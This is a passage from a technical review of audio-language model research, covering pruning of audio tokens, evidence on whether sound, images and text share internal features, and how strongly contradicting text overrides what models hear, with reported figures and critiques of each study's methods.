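Keeping one token in 2.86 therefore makes room for an hour-long lecture. Park and colleagues tested their method, Triage, at that setting on 90 recorded stories, each 20 to 43 minutes long. Only six of the recordings fit the context window with all their tokens. The model answered 58.4% of the questions correctly with Triage, compared with 53.8% when they cut off each recording where the window ended. The encoder still processes all of the audio, so the encoder and the language model's first pass over the prompt together ran only 1.28 to 1.51 times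 as fast.

### Choosing tokens before the language model runs

The simplest way to choose which audio tokens to keep is to rank them by the attention they receive inside the encoder. In *Segmentwise Pruning in Audio-Language Models*, Gibier, Duroselle and colleagues (2025) found that the top-ranked tokens are often adjacent, so many of the tokens kept this way come from a few moments in the clip. They instead divided each clip into ten equal segments and kept the top-ranked tokens from each.

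When it kept only a quarter of its audio tokens, Audio Flamingo 3 lost 2% of its score for describing clips from the Clotho collection and 4% of its accuracy on MMAU, which fell from 0.73 to 0.70. MMAU accuracy fell most on speech questions, from 0.66 to 0.57. It fell from 0.80 to 0.78 on questions about other sounds and stayed at 0.74 on music questions. Random selection did fairly well on captions, scoring 0.42 against 0.49 for the segmentwise method, but keeping the least-attended quarter of the tokens scored only 0.05.

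Triage predicts a different quantity, the attention that each token *will* receive inside the language model:

$$g_i = \sum_{\ell}\ \sum_{h}\ \sum_{q\,\in\,\text{audio}} a_{\ell,h}(q,i), \qquad s_i = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{e}_i + b$$

$g_i$ is the attention that audio token $i$ gets from all audio positions, summed over layers $\ell$ and heads $h$, and $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the token's vector from the encoder and projector. Park and colleagues run the full model on unlabeled clips to measure $g$, and fit $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). Then scoring a new token takes one dot product.

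The rank correlation between $s$ and $g$ was at least 0.69 on eleven of thirteen models. The correlation for encoder attention, the signal that Gibier and colleagues use, never exceeded 0.31 on the seven models that Park and colleagues studied most closely. Position could have produced some of the agreement between $s$ and $g$, since under causal attention more positions can attend to an early token. But when Park and colleagues controlled for position and ten other properties of the sound and its words in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, 95–97% of the correlation remained.

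The score fails only on Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, with correlations of 0.29 and 0.57. The encoder alone can't be the reason, because the score works on two other models that attach Qwen2-Audio's encoder to a different language model. Park and colleagues can predict these failures from how far the audio states move in the first two layers, but they don't explain why the score fails.

High attention doesn't prove that a token matters, but deleting the top-scoring tokens damaged Voxtral's transcripts far more than deleting equally many tokens matched to them in either loudness or spread over the clip. Deleting the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the word error rate by 0.53 more than deleting the loudness-matched set, or about 53 extra errors per 100 words.

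So a small minority of tokens is very hard to replace, at least for transcription. Some of the damage might come from deleting attention sinks, as probably happened when Chen and colleagues removed LLaVA's system prompt.

For multiple-choice questions, Triage removes more tokens at layer 2, based on both $s$ and the attention from the question. Park and colleagues tested four models on three benchmarks, compressing the audio by a factor of 2.2 to 5. On average, Triage scored 4.3 points higher than the strongest competitor, DART, an image method that deletes tokens similar to others. Accuracy was 3.7 points lower on average than with the full audio, and the change ranged from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 11.

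### Why a transcript needs the whole timeline

Suppose somebody says "meet me at noon", each word takes three audio tokens, and the budget allows four tokens out of twelve:

| Word | Scores of its tokens | Kept by "four best overall" | Kept by "best in each quarter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| meet | 9, 8, 7 | 9, 8, 7 | 9 |
| me | 2, 1, 1 | none | 2 |
| at | 3, 2, 1 | none | 3 |
| noon | 6, 5, 4 | 6 | 6 |

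With only the four best tokens overall, the model probably can't write "me" or "at", which make up half of the transcript. But it can still answer "What time is the meeting?", which needs only "noon". *AudioMarathon* reports a similar pattern, in which selecting tokens by attention probably makes models drop common words from their transcripts.

For transcription, Triage therefore divides the timeline into equal bins and keeps the best-scoring token in each. With half of the tokens, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's word error rate on read speech rose from 8.3% to 11.6%. Keeping every second token gave 36.9%, and averaging neighboring tokens gave 34.8%. Each bin at this setting is only two tokens wide, or 80 milliseconds. The large gap between Triage and keeping every second token suggests that neighboring tokens are not near-copies, and that one of the two often holds much more of what the model needs.

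Speech itself offers a reason. In *AudioTETRIS*, Sajid and colleagues start from the idea that speech carries most information where one sound changes into the next, and comparatively little during a steady vowel. They measure how much the encoder's state changes from each token to the one before:

$$d_t = \lVert h_t - h_{t-1} \rVert^2$$

These changes correlate moderately with the boundaries between speech sounds (0.59 to 0.68, after smoothing). AudioTETRIS multiplies $d_t$, rescaled to average 1, by the attention the token receives in the language model, and keeps the tokens with the highest products. On Qwen2-Audio, where Triage's linear score fails, using this method to cut the tokens to a quarter by the last layer raised the word error rate from 4.61% to 8.50%. The rate was 15.56% when tokens were chosen by attention alone and 31.59% when they were chosen at random. Accuracy on the MMAU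 questions fell slightly, from 42.20% to 41.46%.

Larger cuts widen the gap between tasks. In *AudioScorer*, Farag and Yang (2026) compared six ways of choosing which tokens to keep in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, deleting the rest after layer 2. When they kept 10% of the tokens, word accuracy in transcription fell from 97.68% to zero for four methods, to 5.15% for a fifth and to 31.25% for their own. They trained their method to predict how strongly the right answer depends on each token.

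At that setting, only 2.5 tokens a second remain. The written versions of the passages that Park and colleagues gave their models took about 3.5 text tokens per second of speech. An audio token might hold more than one piece of a word, but training a model on 25 tokens a second does little to encourage this.

The same models can also lose most of their tokens with little or no harm on some tasks that aren't about words. With AudioScorer, scores stayed at 100% for music classification, fell only from 99.63% to 97.19% for identifying the speaker's gender, and rose from 33.82% to 43.75% for emotion recognition. Detection of faked speech fell from 90.11% to 32.97%, perhaps because the signs of a fake are brief or spread over the whole clip. So a task tolerates pruning when its evidence lasts throughout the recording or sits in a few prominent moments.

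| Study and model | Audio tokens kept | Where the cut falls | Answering questions | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibier and colleagues, Audio Flamingo 3 | 25% | Before the language model | MMAU 0.73 → 0.70 | Speech questions 0.66 → 0.57 |
| Sajid and colleagues, Qwen2-Audio | 25% by the last layer | In two steps inside it | MMAU 42.2% → 41.5% | Word errors 4.6% → 8.5% |
| Park and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 20% for questions, 50% for transcripts | Before it, and for questions again at layer 2 | Dialogue questions 89.2% → 86.3% | Word errors 8.3% → 11.6% |
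| Farag and Yang, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 10% | After layer 2 | MMAU-Pro 48.57 → 48.51 | Word accuracy 97.7% → 31.3% |

The MMAU-Pro result needs caution, because a score that hardly changes when 90% of the audio is removed may mean that the model gains little from the sound on that benchmark. Running the same questions with silence instead of the audio would show how much the model's accuracy depends on the sound.

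Fine-tuning can also lower the number of tokens a model needs. *Towards Audio Token Compression in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) reports that averaging neighboring tokens doubled the transcription error with one-sixth of the tokens, whereas Park and colleagues found that averaging quadrupled it with half the tokens. According to Sajid and colleagues, the 2025 method depends on fine-tuning the language model. Park and colleagues left their models frozen. The pruning results therefore show how many tokens can be removed from an existing model's input. It might be possible to remove more if the model is trained on the reduced input.

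### Tokens that the model has finished with

In *Stage-Adaptive Token Selection for Efficient Omni-Modal LLMs*, Xin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested when models stop needing audio and image tokens by deleting all of them at a chosen layer and letting the model continue with the text alone. They repeated this at successive depths in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, OmniVinci-9B and Qwen3-Omni, using questions about videos with sound. Performance collapsed when the tokens were deleted in the first half of the layers. It recovered quickly as the deletion point moved past halfway, and deletion beyond about 80% of depth, which is near layer 38 of 48 in Qwen3-Omni, barely reduced performance.

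*From Senses to Decisions* finds the same in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, at a slightly earlier depth. Discarding the audio after layer 26 of 36 left accuracy on multiple-choice questions about what someone said at 50.25%, and discarding the video instead gave 50.75%. Discarding both, along with most of the question text after layer 29, gave 49.75%. These late cuts saved only 9% of the time for the first pass, since most of the computation was already done.

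How early a token can be removed depends on its role. When the prompt contained four candidates and a reference to match them with, the team could discard the candidates after layer 25 but kept the reference until layer 31. This fits their knockout results, in which the candidates' information collects at the reference.

In all of these tests, the model chooses among fixed options. Transcription seems to need the audio through more layers. *Do We Need Distinct Representations for Every Speech Token?* (2026) removed a share of the audio tokens at one layer at a time while Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio transcribed speech. Removal hurt less at deeper layers, and from layer 25 onward, keeping about 26% of the tokens was enough to match the original performance. The transcription tests in *Direct or Mediated?* suggest why some audio tokens are still needed. When Zhang and colleagues cut connections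 in other audio-language models, blocking the generated words from the audio generally damaged the transcripts most.

Removing audio tokens in the middle layers caused unusual errors, such as writing "spirit" for "ghost" and "veil" for "vesture". The paper concludes that the models already represent meaning in these layers but haven't yet determined the exact words. Writing "spirit" would be acceptable in answering a question about the story, but it's a mistake in a transcript.

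### Audio and visual tokens under one budget

Xin and colleagues based their pruning method, SEATS, on their depth results. It removes some repetitive tokens before the language model, keeps the rest through the first half of the layers, gradually removes them between 50% and 80% of depth, and then deletes any that remain. The budgets below are averages over all layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and the scores are means over six benchmarks.

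| Overall budget | Visual tokens kept | Audio tokens kept | SEATS | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 51.2 | 51.2 |
| 35% | 30% | 65% | 51.4 | 49.9 |
| 25% | 20% | 55% | 50.9 | 48.6 |
| 15% | 10% | 45% | 49.5 | 47.0 |
| 10% | 6% | 35% | 48.6 | 45.0 |

At the smallest budget, the model keeps nearly six times as large a share of its audio tokens as of its visual tokens. Xin and colleagues chose this split and didn't search for the limit of either kind, so it doesn't directly show how the two compare. *OmniDrop* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2026; not the team behind Triage) makes a similar choice, keeping 70% of audio tokens and 40% of video tokens before the language model runs.

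The split also reflects the number of tokens of each kind. Judging from the budgets, these tests have about six visual tokens for every audio token. Out of every 100 original tokens, visual and audio combined, the smallest budget keeps about five of each kind.

A better test moves tokens from one kind to the other while keeping the total fixed. Xin and colleagues ran DivPrune, an image-pruning method, at a 25% budget with two different splits. Keeping all of the audio and 12% of the visual tokens gave a mean score of 49.5, while keeping 55% of the audio and 20% of the visual tokens gave 50.0. Replacing almost half of the audio tokens with visual tokens therefore did not lower the average score. On Daily-Omni, a benchmark that relies on audio evidence, keeping all of the audio was slightly better (59.7 against 59.2). These differences are small, and they reflect the benchmark questions more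 than a general limit on how much audio can be removed.

Visual tokens tolerate deep cuts. On Video-MME, DivPrune scored 65.3 with 12% of them, the same as with all tokens. But consecutive video frames show much the same scene, a kind of repetition that a single photograph lacks. LLaVA-1.5, which received single images, already lost a few points when Chen and colleagues removed three quarters of its image tokens.

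Deleting tokens at random allows a comparison of image and audio that doesn't depend on a method for choosing which tokens to keep. In LLaVA-1.5, deleting a random half of the image tokens before the language model lowered the average score by less than a point. In Qwen3-Omni, Park and colleagues kept a random 45% of the audio tokens, and accuracy on questions about spoken dialogues fell from 92.2% to 75.9%. Audio looks much less redundant here, but the image scores come from captions and short questions about photographs, where losing a patch rarely removes a fact, while a question about a dialogue may depend on one word.

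Each token deleted from an image of a printed page can also remove a word, but none of these image and video results comes from a task that requires transcribing text. An experiment could cut the matched speech and page versions of Park and colleagues' passages to the same number of tokens, then ask for both a transcript and an answer. This would show whether audio is hard to prune because of the transcription task or because it is sound.

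Removal percentages are also hard to compare across models because models start with different numbers of tokens. Removing half of Qwen2.5-Omni's 25 audio tokens a second leaves 12.5, which is Phi-4's rate before any compression. When Park and colleagues compressed Phi-4's audio tokens by a factor of 2.86, about 4.4 tokens a second remained and the word error rate rose from 1.7% to 31.2%. Starting counts differ for images too. Half of LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens is 288, almost exactly the number Qwen3-Omni uses for a typical MMMU picture before any pruning.

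## Do sound, images and text share internal features?

A model may represent a bark, a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" in a common way, but researchers who claim this can mean different things. Some mean that the three hidden states lie closer to one another than to the states for a cat. Others mean that one *feature*, a direction in the hidden state that stands for "dog", becomes active in all three cases. Still others mean that the same attention heads and neurons process all three inputs.

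A model could have nearby internal states for sound, images and text, use common features for them, or process them with the same components, and any one of these could be true without the others. There is good evidence that the states lie close together, for sound as well as images. There is much less evidence for common features, and whether the model uses the same components depends on which positions one examines.

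### The semantic hub hypothesis

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that language models map every kind of input into one shared space in their early layers, compute there in the middle layers, and translate the result into the required form at the end. (This is a different team from the one behind *How Vision Becomes Language*.) The name comes from a theory that an area of the human brain's temporal lobe combines information from the different senses. Wu, Yu and colleagues expect the shared space in most models to be organised around English words because most of the training text is English. This would explain why English words surface when such a model reads Chinese.

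For sound, the basic prediction is

$$\cos(h_{\text{sound}},\, h_{\text{its label}}) > \cos(h_{\text{sound}},\, h_{\text{another label}})$$

where the $h$'s are hidden states from the same layer. The mismatched label matters because hidden states in one layer can point in broadly similar directions whatever their content.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 photographs with captions in LLaVA-7B and in Chameleon-7B, a Meta model trained on images and text together from the start. For sound, they tested SALMONN, an audio-language model that attaches a speech encoder and a general sound encoder to a text model, on 1,000 ten-second clips with labels such as "duck quacking". Matching pairs were more similar than mismatched ones in all three models. In SALMONN, the difference appeared in the intermediate layers.

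They point out that training never directly rewarded these models for making the states similar. That is less clear for LLaVA, whose image encoder comes from CLIP, which was trained to give pictures and their captions similar representations. Some of the similarity may come from that encoder. Chameleon has no such encoder, so its result doesn't have this problem.

The comparison with mismatched labels is also quite easy to pass. The representation of a duck's quack will lie closer to "duck quacking" than to "playing cello" even if the model has encoded only that the sound comes from an animal. Mismatched labels from the same category, such as other birds, would show how fine-grained the correspondence is.

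The logit lens gave compatible results. For single-color images, the top word at LLaVA's image positions was the right color name up to about 20% of the time in the intermediate layers. In SALMONN, the words in a clip's own label were more probable than those in a random label. SALMONN's audio tokens don't line up with moments in the recording, so the researchers couldn't check whether each word appeared at the right time.

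It is uncertain at what depth image tokens become similar to text tokens. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compared image tokens with the tokens of a text that gave the same information, layer by layer, in three vision-language models. The similarity rose slowly and became high only in late layers, after the image information had moved to later token positions. But Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens at the input already resemble text states from the middle layers, which a comparison within the same layer can't detect.

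### Steering what the model hears with words

A model might produce similar states for sound and text without using the similarity, so Wu and colleagues also changed a model's hidden states directly. They gave Chameleon an image with two colors, such as red and blue. From some layer onward, they replaced the hidden states of the red patches with the output-matrix row for "green" minus the row for "red", then asked which two colors the image contained. The answer counted as a success only if it named both green and blue, so pushing the model toward the word "green" everywhere would have failed. At the best layers, the intervention succeeded for over 80% of the 48 color combinations.

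For sound, researchers played SALMONN 1,000 recordings of animals and asked "Is this animal a mammal?" If the recording was of a cow, they might add the row for "crow" minus the row for "cow" to the hidden states at layer 13. As they increased the strength of this edit, "yes" became less likely for mammals and more likely for other animals. Neither "crow" nor "cow" is a possible answer to the question, so the model has to use information about the animal to answer it.

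These results show that later layers can treat a written word's direction as information about a picture or a sound, but not that the sound itself reaches those layers along the same direction. One could test that by subtracting the row for "cow" without adding anything in its place. If the model still recognized the animal, it would also have to be representing the sound in some other way.

### Looking for shared features

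A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad h \approx b + D z$$

Each column of $D$ is one direction, and the matching entry of $z$ measures how strongly that direction is present. The function $\sigma$ leaves most entries of $z$ at zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active entries. Researchers then label a feature, for example as "laughter", by looking at the inputs that activate its entry most.

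Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) review 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and explain why such labels need testing. One concept can spread over several features, or a narrow feature can take over part of a broader one, so a concept can be present even when a feature labeled with it is inactive. In several tests, features from models with random weights scored about as well as features from trained models on common measures of interpretability.

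States can be close without sharing a feature. Suppose "dog" points along (1, 0) in pictures and (0.6, 0.8) in text, while "cat" points along (−0.8, 0.6) in text. A dog picture then has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the word "dog" and −0.8 with the word "cat", so it easily passes the test for closeness. But the two dog directions are 53 degrees apart, so a single feature along the text direction would capture only 36% of the squared length of the picture's dog signal.

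In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found gaps of this kind in CLIP and three similar models. Each model has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce one vector for a whole picture or caption. The team trained one autoencoder on the image vectors and another on the caption vectors. They matched image features with text features that tended to activate on the same picture-caption pairs, and measured the angle between the matched features.

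Features that activated together more reliably pointed in more similar directions, but even among pairs with a correlation of at least 0.8, the typical cosine distance was above zero. An image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a cosine distance of 0.42, which corresponds to an angle of about 55 degrees.

This explains why, in earlier work, autoencoders trained on images and text together used one entry for a concept in a picture and a different one for the same concept in a caption. Lee and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that an autoencoder with enough entries reconstructs best when it gives a concept's image and text directions separate entries. So a model may still connect image and text features that a study finds to be separate, and a shared feature may exist only because the autoencoder's training merged two.

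The gap in direction isn't surprising for models like CLIP. Their training rewards placing a picture closer to its own caption than to others, which doesn't require the directions to match. With a correlation of 0.67, the two baseball features could also cover somewhat different things, such as playing fields for one and team names for the other. None of these models contains a language model that reads image tokens, so the result may not hold for LLaVA or Qwen2-VL.

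### Features in a speech synthesizer

For sound, the closest study examines a model that speaks. CosyVoice3 reads text and generates 25 discrete speech tokens a second, using a small language model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) whose hidden states cover both. Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 16,384 features at several of its 24 layers. For each feature, they found the 20 positions that activated it most. If at least 80% were speech positions, they called it an audio feature, and if at most 20% were, a text feature. The rest were mixed. (A dash marks a share that the paper only plots.)

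| Layer | Text features | Audio features | Mixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3% | 45.1% | 42.6% |
| 12 | – | – | 47.3% |
| 14 | – | – | 40.9% |
| 16 | – | 76.1% | – |
| 20 | 21.6% | 74.3% | 4.1% |
| 23 | 83.1% | 14.3% | 2.6% |

Koriagin and colleagues see the peak at layer 12 as consistent with the model fusing text and speech there. The layer 0 result in the first row makes this doubtful. At that layer, the vectors come straight from a lookup table and no information has passed between text and speech positions, yet 42.6% of the features are already mixed. A feature can therefore activate on both kinds of position for reasons unrelated to a shared concept, and the middle layers add fewer than five percentage points to the mixed share.

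The tagging method can also miss shared features. At 25 tokens a second, speech takes about seven times as many tokens as the same words in text, judging by the passages that Park and colleagues used. A feature that responded equally to both would have most of its top 20 positions in the speech, so the method would probably label it an audio feature.

The labels give a second reason for doubt. Koriagin and colleagues asked Gemini to describe each feature at layer 20, then to use only that description to tell inputs that activate the feature from inputs that don't. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, text features scored 0.921, audio features 0.653 and mixed features 0.558. Most mixed features therefore have no description that works much better than chance. A few do, such as one that responds to the sound sequence "ohl" in both text and speech. That feature is a good candidate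 for a shared one, but it links spelling to sound and isn't evidence of shared meaning.

The sudden return to text features at layer 23 may come from the data, since the sequences collected at that layer were much shorter and contained mostly text positions.

Some of the features affect the output. Strengthening a laughter feature raised the measured probability of laughter in the generated speech from 0.015 to 0.791. But the edit applied only at speech positions, so the result doesn't show whether text and speech use the feature in the same way. Activating the "ohl" feature at a text position and listening for a change in the speech would test this.

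Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for a model that listens and answers questions. *AudioSAE* (2026) applies autoencoders to audio-processing models. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies them to codecs, which are networks that compress sound into discrete units, and uses accents as the test case. It remains an open question whether a bark and the word "dog" activate the same feature in Qwen3-Omni.

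### Do the same components do the work?

Nikankin and colleagues compared components directly. They built an image version and a text version of each of five tasks. In one task, the model counts the bananas in a picture or the word "banana" in a list. They then looked in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B for the *circuit* for each version, a small set of attention heads and neurons that can do most of the task by itself.

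To test a circuit, they replaced the activations of every component outside it with activations from a prompt that has a different answer. They measured how much of the original behavior survived:

$$F = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{circuit}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{none}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{full}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{none}}}$$

Here LD is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the other prompt's answer. If LD is 4 for the full model, −4 with everything replaced and 2.8 with only the circuit intact, $F$ is 85%. The chosen circuit is the smallest one with $F$ above 80%.

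The researchers compared the two circuits at three groups of positions. The overlap below is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, rescaled so that random circuits score 0% and identical ones score 100%. They also replaced one part of a circuit with its counterpart from the other version and measured how much performance fell.

| Positions | Overlap between image and text circuits | Effect of swapping that part |
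|---|---|---|
| The image, or the text that replaces it | Close to 0 | Performance drops to the level of random components |
| The question | 12% | Little |
| The answer position | 38% | Little |

The models process an image and the equivalent text with different components, which serve different functions. At the question and answer positions, the components still mostly differ but are interchangeable, which Nikankin and colleagues describe as a form of redundancy.

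If several sets of components can do the same job, a small overlap doesn't prove that the model needs separate machinery for images. The search may simply have picked one sufficient set for images and another for text. Size matters too. On average, text circuits contained 7% of the components and image circuits 15%, partly because images have more tokens. Even if the text circuit lay wholly inside the image circuit, the raw overlap would be only 47%. The swaps are therefore better evidence than the percentages, and they place the difference between images and text mainly in the processing of the image itself. (The team used this result to improve answers about images by back-patching.)

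### Attention heads that follow a speaker

No one seems to have run the same comparison for spoken and written versions of a task inside one model. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) finds small, task-specific circuits in speech encoders but doesn't compare them with circuits for text. The nearest equivalent compares an audio-language model with a text-only model.

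Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, joined five-second clips of six people reading aloud and asked three models to describe what one of the speakers was talking about. The models described the right speaker's topic in 6–16% of trials, no better than the 16.7% expected from guessing. Das then looked for attention heads that might still follow the question. For each head, Das measured the attention from the last prompt position to each of the six clips, then calculated the fraction of the total that went to the clip the question asked about.

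Das ranked attention heads by the fraction of their audio attention that goes to the clip the question asks about. With six clips, a head that gives 10% of its attention to each clip, whatever the question, would have a fraction of one sixth. A head that gives 3% to the right clip and 0.2% to each of the others would rank higher, with a fraction of three quarters, even though it attends to the audio much less. Das took the top 100 heads and pushed their attention toward one clip by adding a constant to their scores for it and subtracting the same constant for the other five. The models then described the chosen speaker in 90.7–99.0% of trials.

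To compare audio with text, Das used a written version of the task, with six numbered passages in place of the clips. He used it to rank the heads of the text-only model that each audio model was built from, or of a close relative in the case of Qwen2-Audio. He then applied the same intervention to those heads in the audio model.

| Model | Top heads shared between audio and text, of 100 | Expected by chance | Right speaker, heads chosen on text | Right speaker, random heads |
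|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 66 | 24.5 | 95.0% | 12.5% |
| Ultravox | 71 | 19.9 | 85.0% | 45.0% |
| SALMONN | 74 | 19.5 | 80.8% | 15.0% |

Some overlap between audio and text features was bound to appear in Ultravox because its language model is a frozen copy of Llama. Qwen2-Audio gives stronger evidence of shared features because its language model was trained jointly on audio and has different weights from the text model.

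A random selection from the top 100 audio heads worked nearly as well as the same number of heads shared with the text model. Das therefore doesn't claim that the shared heads work because the text model has them too. The models also fail the task without help. The experiment identifies heads that can be used to direct a model to a speaker, but it doesn't explain why the models don't use them well on their own.

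The studies report overlap with text on different scales, which makes it look far larger for sound than for images. On the scale that Nikankin and colleagues use, Das's figures for sound are 41%, 49% and 54%, compared with 38% for images at the answer position, where Das also measured attention. Das used a stricter chance level, based on random heads from the same layers, and counted only heads, while the image figure averages heads and neurons. The results suggest that sound and images rely to a similar degree on components that also serve text when the model is selecting information for its answer. Neither study supports the idea that the model *processes* the sound or the picture with the components it uses for text, and nobody has tested that for sound.

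### Knowledge that doesn't carry over

If a bark and the word "dog" led to the same internal state, a model should be able to reason about either one equally well. Çoban, Mandel and Devaney (2024), in *What do MLLMs hear?*, tested this with LTU, an early audio-language model built on LLaMA. They asked it to caption recordings from the Alaskan tundra and matched the captions to labels such as "insect" or "grouse". Grouse were hard to identify, so they added a written description of the bird's calls to the prompt, which should have helped a model that could connect the description with the sound. Of two accuracy measures for grouse, F1 rose slightly from 0.41 to 0.46, while AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.76. A classifier trained on the recordings reached an F1 of 0.80 and an AUC of 0.97.

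They then asked LTU about categories. It always answered correctly when asked in text whether a songbird is a type of bird. When a recording replaced the word, the typical rate of correct answers was 28.1% for clips from AudioSet, a large public collection, and zero for the Alaskan clips. Yet when they asked whether the sound was similar to a synonym of the right label, the typical rate was 100% for both. They conclude that the model links a sound to a word without linking it to the text model's information about that word.

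The wording of the audio question may account for part of the failure. It was "Is the sound of the object in this audio signal a type of bird?" The literal answer is no, since a chirp isn't a bird. The written question didn't have this problem. Çoban and colleagues also call their experiments exploratory, and they tested a single model from 2023.

The result is compatible with the steering experiment on SALMONN, in which adding the direction of an animal's name changed whether the model judged the animal to be a mammal. So the model can use its knowledge of categories once it represents the animal as a word. LTU may not have formed that representation, or may have formed it too late. Running the category questions on SALMONN with and without the added direction would show whether the model fails to get from the sound to the word or from the word to the category.

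### Spoken questions about pictures

Another question is how well audio-visual models connect sound with images when they have learned to connect each with text. Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating and Enhancing Vision-Audio Capability in Omnimodal Large Language Models*, turned written questions about images into speech and gave both versions to three open models. When the questions were spoken instead of written, average scores across eight tests fell by 62.2 points for VITA, 35.1 for VITA-1.5 and 19.2 for Megrez.

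The MMAlign test measures alignment more directly. Each of its 600 items shows an image with two short captions, and the model has to pick the correct caption. The wrong caption changes an attribute or a relation, for instance by swapping who does what to whom.

| Model | Written question | Spoken question |
|---|---|---|
| VITA | 64.7% | 1.8% |
| VITA-1.5 | 75.7% | 32.8% |
| Megrez | 57.0% | 51.0% |

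Hu and colleagues conclude that sound and images align less well than text and images. But picking one of two captions at random would score 50%, so VITA's 1.8% means that it hardly ever gave a valid answer to a spoken question, possibly because it misheard the captions or didn't follow the instruction. Megrez gives the fairest comparison, but it was barely above guessing even with written questions. All these figures measure answers, so they can't show how close the hidden states for sound and images are. Having the models transcribe the spoken questions first would separate mishearing from a failure to connect sound with the picture.

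The team also found that in Megrez's middle and later layers, the tokens of a spoken question attended less to the image and more to the question itself than the tokens of a written question did. Part of this shift could come from the greater number of tokens in a spoken question.

Hu and colleagues suggest that models answer spoken questions about images less well than written ones because of how they are trained. Developers typically align images with text and sound with text, but not images with sound directly. To compensate, Hu and colleagues trained models to give a spoken question the same answer probabilities as its written version. In a one-billion-parameter model with audio added, the average score on spoken questions was 21.2 after ordinary training and 33.8 after the new method, compared with 49.7 on written questions. A two-billion-parameter version improved from 22.5 to 36.6,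 compared with 53.9 on written questions. In both cases, the method closed about 45% of the gap without any new information about the images, so a good part of the weakness came from how the models had learned to handle spoken questions.

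## How strongly does text override what the model hears?

When written text contradicts a recording, audio-language models often follow the text, a tendency researchers call text dominance. Measured rates range from 2% to almost 100%, depending on the model, the wording of the prompt and what the text and recording disagree about.

### A false description of the sound

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *When Audio and Text Disagree*, tested seven open models on 3,000 clips. The models answered questions about everyday sounds, named the emotion in lines from the TV series *Friends*, and classified vocal sounds that aren't speech. Each clip came with an accurate, contradicting or irrelevant text description. For example, if the question was "Are people speaking?" and the answer was yes, the contradicting text was "There are no people speaking." The table gives percent accuracy on the questions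 about everyday sounds.

| Model | No text | Accurate text | Contradicting text | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio-Chat | 87.8 | 100.0 | 1.7 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 87.5 | 100.0 | 1.5 | 75.5 |
| SeaLLMs-Audio-7B | 72.8 | 99.9 | 1.3 | 81.8 |
| SALMONN-13B | 70.0 | 99.4 | 2.7 | 55.3 |
| Audio Flamingo 2 | 68.0 | 90.4 | 35.3 | 57.5 |
| SALMONN-7B | 62.2 | 99.4 | 1.7 | 73.8 |
| Gazelle | 60.5 | 87.2 | 3.5 | 43.6 |

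On emotion, six of the seven models scored 0.1% or less with contradicting text. Audio Flamingo 2 was again the exception, at 15.9%.

To measure the effect on answers that a model would otherwise get right, they compute a text influence rate. For contradicting text it is

$$\mathrm{TIR} = \frac{\#\{\text{questions right without text but wrong with it}\}}{\#\{\text{questions right without text}\}}$$

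Suppose Qwen-Audio-Chat answers 1,000 questions. Without text it gets 878 right. Its rate is 98.3%, so the contradicting text turns 863 of those answers wrong and leaves 15 right. It gets 17 right in all, so two of them must be questions that it had missed before. (The formula printed in the paper divides by all 1,000 questions. That can't be what they calculated, because the rate could then never exceed 87.8%.)

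Text can change a model's answers even when it doesn't contradict the sound. Irrelevant descriptions raised SALMONN-7B's accuracy by almost 12 points, which suggests that its answers are sensitive to the prompt in general. But that effect is too small to explain a fall to 1.7%.

### Is it reasonable to follow the text?

The prompt introduces the text as "descriptions derived from audio content", which a person who had heard a muffled clip might well trust. The prompt also says that the text may be accurate, inaccurate or irrelevant, and instructs the model to use discretion.

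A model should follow text that contradicts its own answer only when the text is more likely to be right, assuming the errors in the two are independent. In this benchmark, the descriptions relevant to the question are right half the time. Without text, Qwen2-Audio names the emotion correctly in 41.8% of clips, so following the descriptions would be its best policy there if it had information about their accuracy. On everyday sounds it is right 87.5% of the time, so following the text is a bad policy.

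Prompting Qwen2-Audio to prioritize the audio over the description raised its accuracy on everyday sounds with contradicting text only from 1.5% to 1.8%. Warning the model that it tends to trust text helped more, but the paper gives the result as 17.4% in one place and 6.9% in another. On emotion, no prompt raised the score above zero.

Fine-tuning Qwen2-Audio on 1,000 mismatched examples worked better, raising accuracy to 42.1% on everyday sounds and 43.8% on emotion. On vocal sounds, which weren't in the training data, accuracy rose only from 11.8% to 17.7%. The influence rate after training was 18.7%, which implies that the model got at most about 52% of the everyday-sound questions right without text, down from 87.5% before training.

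### Altered transcripts

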